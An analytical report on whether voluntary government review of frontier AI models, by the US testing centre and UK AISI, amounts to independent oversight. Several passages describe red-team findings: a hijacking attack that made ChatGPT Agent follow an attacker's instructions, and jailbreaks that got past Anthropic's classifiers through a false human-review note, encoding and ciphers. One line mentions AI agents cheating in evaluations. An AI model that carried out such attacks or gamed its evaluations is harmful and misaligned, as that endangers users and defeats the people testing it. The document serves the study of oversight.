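# Government review of AI models without enforcement powers: can it be meaningful, independent oversight?

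## What a model review body does, and how to judge its oversight

In a government review of an AI model, a public body examines a powerful model, usually before its developer releases it, and reports what it finds. The United States does this through a testing centre in the Commerce Department, called CAISI until autumn 2026 and CAISSI since. Britain does it through the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Neither body can stop a release, impose a fine or compel a company to hand over a model. Companies take part voluntarily and have helped decide what the reviewers test, when, and under what disclosure terms. People disagree about whether this counts as oversight. Medicines, aviation, nuclear power and accounting have had review bodies both with and without such powers, and their records offer evidence on the question.

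### The models and the tests

The models under review are frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several definitions of the term and concludes that none is generally agreed on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model or system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of capability tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the term by capability, and sets no threshold for a model's size or for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it.

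Regulators often still prefer compute, because a company can use it to predict whether a rule will apply. But it has become a worse measure. Early rules were based on the compute developers used for pre-training, the first stage in making a language model. Brundage and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning, a later stage, and the computing power a model uses while it runs have since grown in importance. They admit that their own definition also has a gap, because a model with specialised training could be dangerous in one field and mediocre in general. Whoever picks the definition therefore also decides which models escape review.

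To carry out a pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model before its public release, an evaluator first needs access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this into access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, the evaluator can question the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is complete and includes the ability to retrain the model for a test. Deeper access makes an evaluator less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also increases the risk of leaking a trade secret.

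Evaluators often get only the more limited kinds of access in this range, and for days rather than weeks. UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the developer Anthropic. An evaluator with a week runs existing tests, because designing a new one for an unfamiliar model, or repeating one that gave a strange result, takes longer.

The tests are meant to show what a model could do if misused or left to act alone. The British AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, described studies of how much more a malicious user could do with a model than without it. It also described tests of agents, which make longer plans and use tools such as web browsers with little supervision. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, so evaluators want a version that does not refuse. The Decoder's *US government now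 has pre-release access to AI models* reported in May 2026 that developers supply the American centre with versions that have weaker safeguards, and that the centre had done more than 40 evaluations.

The review body then writes a report, which may go to the company alone, to ministers, or in part to the public. techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, wrote that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential, to prevent manipulation, and publish selected parts of its results. Unless some authority has enforcement powers, the company then decides whether to delay the model, add safeguards, restrict who may use it, or release it unchanged.

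### Examining, advising, licensing and penalising

The word "review" covers activities that give a public body very different degrees of influence over a company. Examining a model means establishing facts about it, while advising also includes telling the developer what it should do about them. UK AISI does both. It is not a regulator, and techUK reports that it does not intend its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe". It calls itself a "supplementary layer of oversight".

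A licensing authority controls the release itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches how this might work, with a regulator that reviews independent tests and either authorises deployment or demands more tests, more safeguards or further training. If an examiner without this power runs out of time, the model is released on schedule with only a thin report. Under licensing, the model stays unreleased until the authority has enough evidence, which gives the company a reason to provide it quickly. Penalties come later and require a rule that the company broke and an authority able to prove the breach, and a rich enough company may treat the fine as a business expense.

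Voluntary review and licensing can be hard to separate in practice. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) uses the language of licensing for an American framework that was voluntary on paper and that the administration had not published at the time. A company that needs a government's goodwill for other reasons may find it hard to refuse the government's requests, so the legal label alone doesn't show how voluntary a review is.

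### The case against and the case for

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) appeared in May, days after news that the Trump administration was considering a working group of officials and industry executives. The group would have worked out how to vet new models before release, though not necessarily how to block any. Hatheway makes two objections, either of which could hold without the other. The first is that review without consequence is not meaningful oversight. The second is that a working group co-designed with the companies under review cannot be independent of them.

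Independence depends partly on resources. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Academics who remain often need a corporate partner for their computing, which shapes the questions they ask. She contrasts this with medicines, where companies must run clinical trials under rules that a public agency sets.

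She proposes a network of institutes at universities or non-profits, with their own computers and funding from government and philanthropy, that would test models before and after release and publish the results. This would answer the objection about independence. But the institutes would have no enforcement powers either, so the objection that reviews have no consequences would largely remain, unless publication counts as a consequence. Even METR, the non-profit evaluator she praises, has difficulty being independent, because it gets its early access from OpenAI and Anthropic and uses computing credits from the companies it works with.

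Defenders of voluntary review start with the access a reviewer can get. In the paper that introduced its AI institute, the UK government argued that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. It also argued that governments will not regulate well until they understand the technology better. The AI Security Institute says its close collaboration with companies gives it a privileged view of how they develop their models. A court order might get a reviewer the model, but it probably would not get an engineer willing to explain why a test result looks odd.

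A reviewer can also adapt quickly, changing its tests with each new model, whereas a statute that names the wrong measure stays wrong until the legislature amends it. A company can fix a weakness if it learns of it early. The UK government reports that the institute works with developers to turn its findings into stronger safeguards. In another government statement, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the aim as fixing vulnerabilities before models are widely used.

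These are a government's descriptions of its own institute, and access by invitation can fail. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* noted reports that three of the four major developers had not given the government's institute the early access it had requested. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that by July 2026 Narayan could tell Parliament that the institute was receiving recent leading models before release. Access therefore improved without a statute, but Narayan left legislation open as a possibility, and a company may cooperate partly to avoid it.

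Taylor (2026), who helped set up the American centre in 2023, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the centre was too distant from the companies, and that its evaluators needed to work inside the laboratories but lacked the funding and access to do so. Yet Taylor also opposes a proposed standards body that the laboratories would fund, because it would put measurement inside the institutions being measured. In Taylor's view, a published method that outsiders can repeat keeps embedded engineers honest. If that is right, a reviewer can work closely with a company's engineers and still be independent of its management, provided that someone other than the company funds the review and anyone can check the work.

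### Five questions

Arguments this general do not settle much, because "voluntary review" covers arrangements with little in common. Five questions show how these arrangements differ, both in AI and in older industries.

1. Who secures access? The reviewer may have a legal right to the product, a contract, or only an invitation. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators who hope for an invitation to the next model may feel pressure to soften what they say about this one.

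2. Who designs the test? The AI Security Institute designs and runs its own evaluations. But a company that decides when the model arrives, and how much of it the evaluators may see, has designed part of the test all the same.

3. Who sees the result? A finding that stays between reviewer and company cannot cost the company a customer, and nobody else can tell whether it was any good.

4. Who must act on it? The duty may fall on the company, on another authority, or on a gatekeeper, meaning an outside party such as an insurer, a journal or a large customer that controls something the company needs. It may also fall on no one.

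5. Who controls the reviewer's money and staff? Where companies pay, Brundage and colleagues warn, auditing can decline into rubber-stamping. Public money, of which UK AISI has £66 million a year, removes that pressure and leaves a political one: staff of the American centre were reporting informally to a White House office in late 2026, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### An illustration: when a company heeds a finding

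A finding with no legal force can still move a company if ignoring it looks expensive. The figures here are invented. Suppose a reviewer reports a serious flaw, and the repair would delay release at a cost of $50 million. If the company releases the model anyway, there is a 20 percent chance that publicity about the finding costs it $100 million, and a 4 percent chance that another authority, say a court or a foreign regulator, costs it $1 billion. The company complies when

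cost of delay < (chance of publicity loss × its size) + (chance of loss through another authority × its size).

The right-hand side is 0.20 × $100m + 0.04 × $1,000m = $20m + $40m = $60m. That exceeds $50 million, so the company waits. If the reviewer keeps the report secret, the publicity term drops out, the expected loss falls to $40 million, and the company releases the model.

The reviewer has no powers in either version. Two thirds of the pressure on the company comes from an authority that never examined the model. Publication adds the remaining third, which is enough to change the company's decision. But if a rival were about to launch and delay cost $65 million, the company would ignore even a published finding.

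The calculation assumes that the company weighs losses only by their probability and that delay removes both risks. It also assumes that secrecy leaves the 4 percent unchanged, which favors secrecy, since a court can hardly act on a finding it has never seen. More seriously, the calculation omits harm to people who cannot make the company pay. If a flaw might do $10 billion of damage to strangers, the inequality includes only the part the company would bear. Where that part is small, publicity will not make the company account for the rest, and the argument for a power to stop the release is strongest.

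### An illustration: when the company designs the test

Hatheway's worry about co-design has a precise counterpart in economics. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to rule correctly. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report the outcome in full. The judge knows all this and draws the correct inference from the result, yet still convicts twice as many defendants as are guilty.

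Put a company in the prosecutor's place and a reviewer in the judge's. Again as an illustration, let 30 of every 100 models be safe, and let the reviewer clear any model that is at least 50 percent likely to be safe. Without a test it clears nothing, since 30 percent falls short. With a test that reveals the truth it clears the 30 safe models. The company can do better by designing a test that every safe model passes and that a fraction *q* of unsafe models pass too. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a model which passed is safe is

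0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

This is at least one half as long as 0.7*q* is at most 0.3, so the company sets *q* at 3/7. All 30 safe models pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones, so half of the 60 models the reviewer clears are unsafe.

| Test | Safe models cleared | Unsafe models cleared | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The company's design | 30 | 30 | 70 |

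In the last column, the reviewer makes as many correct decisions with the company's test as with no test, although nobody has lied to it and it has made no mistake in reasoning. Such a test need not look rigged. For example, every safe model and many unsafe ones would pass a few days of questioning, which is too short to bring out abilities that take patience to find.

The result assumes that the company and the reviewer start from the same 30 percent, and that the company has no private knowledge of which kind of model it has. It also assumes that the reviewer knows how the test works and clears a model when the odds are exactly even, and that the company reports honestly. The last assumption matters less than one might expect, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating would gain the company more against a reviewer who reasons this well, though another way might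 against a reviewer who reasons worse.

Most importantly, the reviewer has no test of its own. When a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, any further evidence is valuable, and Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little would leave their judge better off. If the reviewer had a second test that never failed a safe model and caught one unsafe model in three, it would catch 10 of the 30 unsafe models that got through, and the reviewer's correct decisions would rise from 70 to 80.

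But a company that knows about the second test can loosen the first. It then lets 45 unsafe models through, the reviewer catches 15 of them, and the total is back to 60 clearances, half of them unsafe. On these numbers, the reviewer's test makes a lasting difference only if it catches more than four in seven unsafe models. This is a reason for UK AISI to keep its methods confidential, and a reason against Taylor's proposal to publish them. Taylor replies that the algorithms protecting federal computer systems are public, and that people trust the standards for that reason. This argument works for tests that are no easier to pass when their details are known, but probably few tests of AI models are like that yet.

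A reviewer could also get better evidence by committing to refuse clearance to any model about which doubt remained. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that a party receiving evidence could force a fully informative test if it were able to bind itself in this way. The power to refuse therefore affects the quality of the evidence as well as what happens afterwards. An adviser can announce the same policy, but a company that may release its model without clearance has little reason to care.

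### Regulatory capture

A reviewer may come to serve the industry instead of trying to get the answer right. This is called regulatory capture, an idea that owes most to the economist George Stigler. His 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* proposed that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. An industry can use the state's coercive power to keep out new rivals or hold up prices. A compact group of producers can organise for this more easily than scattered consumers can, a point Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021). The phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in Stigler's article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's faults.

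*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture more strictly, as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Capture is weak if the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation, and strong if the public would be better off abolishing or replacing the whole arrangement. It can also be corrosive, when firms get rules loosened or left unenforced, and cultural, when officials adopt the industry's way of seeing things.

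A review body without powers cannot shut out a competitor, and it has little of the coercive power that Stigler's industries wanted. The corrosive and cultural forms of capture are likelier dangers, as is the use of weak supervision to head off harsher laws. Carpenter and Moss quote an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to be US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would shield the railroads from harsher laws. Critics of voluntary AI review fear much the same bargain. Scholars have often cited the letter as proof that the railroads had captured the commission, but it records only what one lawyer expected.

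Carpenter and Moss ask for more than that before anyone claims capture. The claimant must give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry acted with intent and plausibly caused a good part of the shift. When companies openly help reviewers design AI tests, that is some of the action required, but it does not by itself show that policy shifted. Showing that would require evidence that a reviewer dropped tests or softened findings because a company pressed it to.

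## The American testing centre, 2023 to 2026

Reporters have described White House officials pressing the American centre to withhold its findings, but they have not described such pressure from the companies under review. One of those companies, OpenAI, has lobbied to protect the centre. The centre's history is therefore evidence about independence from politicians at least as much as about independence from industry.

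### From safety institute to point of contact

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute after an executive order on AI in 2023. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes its purpose as advancing the science of AI safety and addressing the risks of advanced AI by developing tests and guidelines.

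The second Trump administration kept the institute but changed its name. In May 2025 the plan was to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), and an early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities. By June "safety" had been dropped from the name, and the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him saying that people want a place to ask whether a model is safe, and adding, "we're not going to regulate it".

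In June 2025 NIST (2025) described the centre's new role as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government for testing and collaborative research. That description still stands, but the centre's name has changed. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis float ‘hall monitor-type’ AI* reports that in September 2026 Trump signed an order requiring the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. That autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

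NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current remit, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security. The centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including whether an adversary's system contains a backdoor. Its remit includes representing American interests abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and helping to secure US dominance of international standards.

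Tom's Hardware judged that the centre's core function had stayed largely the same through the first renaming, which seems right about the tests. The diplomatic duties are harder to reconcile with independence, because an examiner that also defends American companies against foreign regulators has a reason not to publish a finding those regulators could use. There is no evidence that the centre has ever withheld a finding for that reason. "Point of contact" may also mean only that a company can call one office instead of six, and a reviewer that depends on invitations probably gets more of them that way. The word "demonstrable" leaves less room for dangers that nobody has yet shown, though the centre has written about AI agents that cheat in evaluations, which is not a traditional weapons risk.

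### The agreements

NIST announced the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive a company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the company would jointly study how to measure the models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

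The Trump administration later renegotiated both earlier agreements. On 5 May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and said the earlier ones now reflected Lutnick's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme of July 2025. With the May signings, all five of the biggest American developers had agreed to testing before release. The renegotiation shows that a new administration could reopen the terms, but NIST did not identify any clause that had changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' obligations grew or shrank.

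Under the May agreements, the centre evaluates models before release, often using versions with weakened safeguards. It may assess them again after release, and it does other research with the developers. The centre's staff do much of the testing, but evaluators from elsewhere in government may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that the centre convenes from several agencies. Testing can also take place in classified settings. The company gets information it can use for what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", and the government learns more about what the models can do and how American developers compare with foreign ones.

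NIST's announcements summarise these agreements without reproducing them. For 2024 they give the legal form, but for May 2026 NIST wrote only of "agreements". The full text would show how many days before release a company must provide a model, who may publish what, whether a company can strike out a passage, and how either side can withdraw. The public doesn't know these details, which largely determine how much a review is worth.

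NIST also did not mention any penalty for a company that declines. Under a non-binding memorandum, a company could stop sending models without breaking the law, and the centre would then have to wait for the public release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nobody at the companies or in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to the centre.

Refusing might still have consequences for a developer. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the May agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory review. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. The dispute was unrelated to the testing agreement, which Anthropic kept and renegotiated, but it showed every developer that this government would use its powers against a company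 that refused it something. This makes Conner's doubts about how voluntary the American framework is look stronger.

### Flaws found and fixed

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. This shows that developers do hand models over, but the quality of the evaluations is hard to judge from the total because NIST did not break it down by company, length of test or result. The best evidence of what the testers can do comes from two cases that the companies themselves described in September 2025.

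One test concerned ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre's team used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. The team found two new security flaws of a conventional kind, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. The testers then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which makes an AI agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The combination worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The centre told OpenAI at once, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

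The other case concerned Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that try to catch jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave the American and British testers: early versions of the filters, models with protection ranging from none to full, internal documents on how the safeguards worked, and the filters' scores, which let testers see immediately whether an attack was getting closer to success. This is much more than the black-box access evaluators often get.

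The testers found that they could get material past the filter by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. Anthropic patched this flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests, by encoding the exchange in a form the filters did not recognise. A patch would have stopped only that one attack, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address all attacks of that kind. Other attacks used ciphers or broke a harmful text into harmless-looking pieces.

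These results support the claim that close cooperation finds flaws a more distant examiner would miss. They are also the easiest kind of finding for a company to act on, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants criminals to hijack its product, and a one-day repair costs almost nothing compared with the $50 million delay imagined earlier. ChatGPT Agent was already on sale when its flaws were found, so they did not test whether OpenAI would have delayed a launch. Neither company's account includes a case in which it had to decide whether to follow the centre's advice to delay.

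The companies also wrote the detailed public accounts of this work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that the work took place and referred readers to the two companies' blog posts for details. Anthropic mostly credits its findings to the American and British teams together, so it is impossible to tell how much the American centre contributed. Readers who rely on the companies' accounts learn only about the flaws the companies chose to describe.

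### Chinese models and a chemistry test

The centre has written more freely about Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and in July it published an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The centre therefore needed no permission or agreement from Z.ai to test GLM-5.2, and its report was ready 22 days after the model came out.

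NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. It matched Anthropic's four-month-old Opus 4.6 in cyber abilities. Its safeguards let it help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. It did appear harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models the centre had tested. However, this resistance gives less protection than it seems to because, as the centre pointed out, someone who runs the model on their own machine can get round its safeguards.

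The centre compares models on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, a model 200 points ahead has a 76 percent chance and a model 400 points ahead has a 91 percent chance. The centre can use this scale to say how many months one developer trails another, which matters to officials concerned with international competition, but the scale does not measure whether a model is safe to release.

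Some of the centre's tests come from outside the government. The centre developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions published in October 2026, with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for government and private customers. Many chemistry facts are dual-use, meaning they can help someone make a medicine or a poison. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem contains realistic questions whose purpose is unclear.

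Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. The typical model answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two thirds. More troubling, models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern. The score measures whether the answers are correct, not whether a novice could use them. Measuring how much a novice gains from using a model, which the field calls uplift, is a separate problem, and the centre asked for public comment on a draft guide to it in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

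DualChem is a mild case of co-design. It rests on a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and a company, which Scale and the government announced in February 2025. Scale proposed the partnership and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, and its policy chief, Max Fenkell, says that analysing the results and deciding policy must be left to the government. Scale is not one of the five developers with testing agreements, but it sells to the private sector and announced the first results itself.

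NIST also lists a memorandum between the centre and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, to support evaluation of AI models at the point of purchase. A buyer can turn down a product that tests badly, so if the agency's purchasing officers came to rely on the centre's results, those results would influence which models the government buys, without any new regulatory power. In its summary, however, NIST mentions only support and does not say that a poor result would block a sale.

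### A director, an announcement and the reports

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and had given up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country to take the job. The White House acted after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report that MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* summarises. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with the company.

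The administration seems to have objected to Anthropic in particular. There is a reasonable case for keeping a company's recent employees from examining it, but Burns had given up his financial stake, and the administration does not seem to have applied the principle generally. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and was still in his post in July. Any later director would know that a finding in Anthropic's favour might look disloyal, which is a problem because the centre has to report on Anthropic's models.

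The next director, Chris Fall, came from the office of the deputy commerce secretary and resigned in July. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

Meanwhile, the announcement of the May agreements had disappeared within a week of its publication. Its link led first to an error message and later to the centre's general website, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found. White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on model testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. NIST's text survives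 on a press-release service, and nothing suggests that the agreements lapsed, but the public briefly lost the main official account of what five companies had agreed to.

In June White House officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration put the new order, Executive Order 14409, into effect. The centre kept testing and working with other agencies. Some officials read the instruction as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control over evaluation, and complained that the executive order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A national security memo from the same period discussed AI threats but left the centre out.

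The centre published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, after the halt, and its uplift guidance in November, so the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* was too broad when it reported that month that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The administration either relaxed the instruction or never meant it to cover Chinese models. Members of Congress were asking in August why the reports had stopped, which suggests that normal publication had not resumed. The known exceptions are a report on a foreign competitor and papers on method, neither of which could embarrass an American company or the administration.

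The centre could describe American models as it did GLM-5.2, in a summary that gave ratings and comparisons without revealing how to carry out an attack. The details may need to stay secret, because a full account of how a model breaks into networks could help someone who wants to do the same. But without published summaries, an American developer has little bad publicity to fear from a finding.

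### Ten million dollars or fifteen

The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, while Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal agencies' technology projects. Transformer includes one year's share of the loan, $5 million, and the Associated Press leaves the loan out. The smaller figure is the better guide to what the centre can count on, since the loan runs out. On either figure, its British counterpart has several times as much, and a bill in the House of Representatives would raise the American centre's budget only to $20 million.

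Transformer reports that people in Washington rate the centre's technical staff among the best in the government. But a small budget limits what they can do in the few days or weeks that developers allow for testing each new model. The system cards that companies publish to describe new models and their testing may reflect this. Those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several flaws found by British testers and none found by the American centre. However, the companies write the cards and may have left out flaws that the centre found, which the centre could not easily point out while its own reports were suspended.

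### Allies in industry and in the White House

In June 2026 OpenAI published a policy blueprint calling for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the centre was capable of sophisticated testing. The company had also talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's power. A cynic would recall Olney's advice to the railroads and say that a company prefers a small reviewer that cannot stop it to national security officials who might. Analysts did expect developers to worry that such officials would slow their releases.

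The other explanation is that the centre had found serious flaws in OpenAI's product and helped the company fix them. Both motives can be at work, and the lobbying alone is not enough to tell them apart. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the lobbying is not evidence of capture, because nobody has shown that the centre softened a test or a finding for OpenAI. Outsiders would struggle to show this or rule it out, because most of the centre's findings on American models are unpublished.

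By autumn the centre was also moving closer to the White House. On 12 October CNA carried a report, first published by The Information, that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the planned transfer to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press about informal reporting to a White House office.

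Critics fear that politicians will alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others reply that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The events of the summer lend some support to that reply. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, the centre had apparently tested one of them days before, and its director had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among people with influence over the president. The centre's distance from the White House had not protected its work from politics and had kept its experts out of the discussion.

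No extra money had followed by November, although the arrangement was new. Being closer to decision-making would make the centre a better adviser to the government. It would do less to make the centre independent, because the transferred officials would report to two men, one of whom, Cairncross, had already told the centre once to stop publishing.

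## The 2026 executive order and the export-control order against Anthropic

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary review of powerful models and stated that nothing in the review authorised a licensing system. White House officials were putting the order into effect when they told the testing centre to stop publishing that month. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its separate power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, which had been out for three days. Any company now considering the voluntary review knows that the government can use export controls to force a model's withdrawal.

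### Section 3 of the order

The review is based on section 3 of the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of models' cyber abilities, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting several other officials. It is slightly unclear whether this means setting the threshold, deciding which models exceed it, or both, but the order names nobody else for either job.

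Only cyber abilities count towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but had weak hacking abilities would fall below it. The Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre, helps design the process, but the order does not list it among those the NSA director must consult about the determination.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". It lets a developer ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners. Because the partners get the model before the public does, the government's access may end well before public release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime. Many news reports left out the partners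 and described the period as 30 days before public release.

The order's 30-day review period is a maximum, so a developer that offers three days still complies. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. THE Journal's *White House Issues New AI Security Framework* (2026) reports that Trump had refused to sign a version of the order on 21 May because he feared losing ground to China. American drug trials also begin with a 30-day review, but the regulator can stop the trial. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

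Under its last clause, the section does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House went further and denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models at all, saying such overreach would chill free speech and innovation.

The clause is weaker than it seems, because it limits only what officials may do under section 3, while section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore require a licence for a model under export law without breaching the order. Section 5 also rules out any right to enforce the order against the government in court, so a company that felt misled could not sue under it.

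### How far the companies designed it

The White House had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its early ideas before Hatheway objected in May to the proposed working group of executives and officials, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The signed order does not create a working group, but Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the order. That work would have begun in late April, about six weeks before Trump signed the order.

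Reports conflict on how much of the framework the companies had seen. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the same three companies commented on a draft before the 1 August deadline. Data Privacy + Security Insider reports that the national cyber director's office circulated the draft and that the three submitted joint edits. But on 4 August, the day the White House briefed the industry, people familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the framework's details. Both accounts could be true if three companies had edited a draft but none of the four had seen the final text. No report about the draft mentions Meta.

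So there was co-design, but probably less than in the May plan, and it seems to have covered the terms of access more than the tests. The NSA designs the benchmark and keeps it secret, which protects against the danger in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. The companies still decide when to submit a model and in what state. Officials reportedly encouraged them to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the government more likely to test the version the public will get, but leaves less time to fix any problems.

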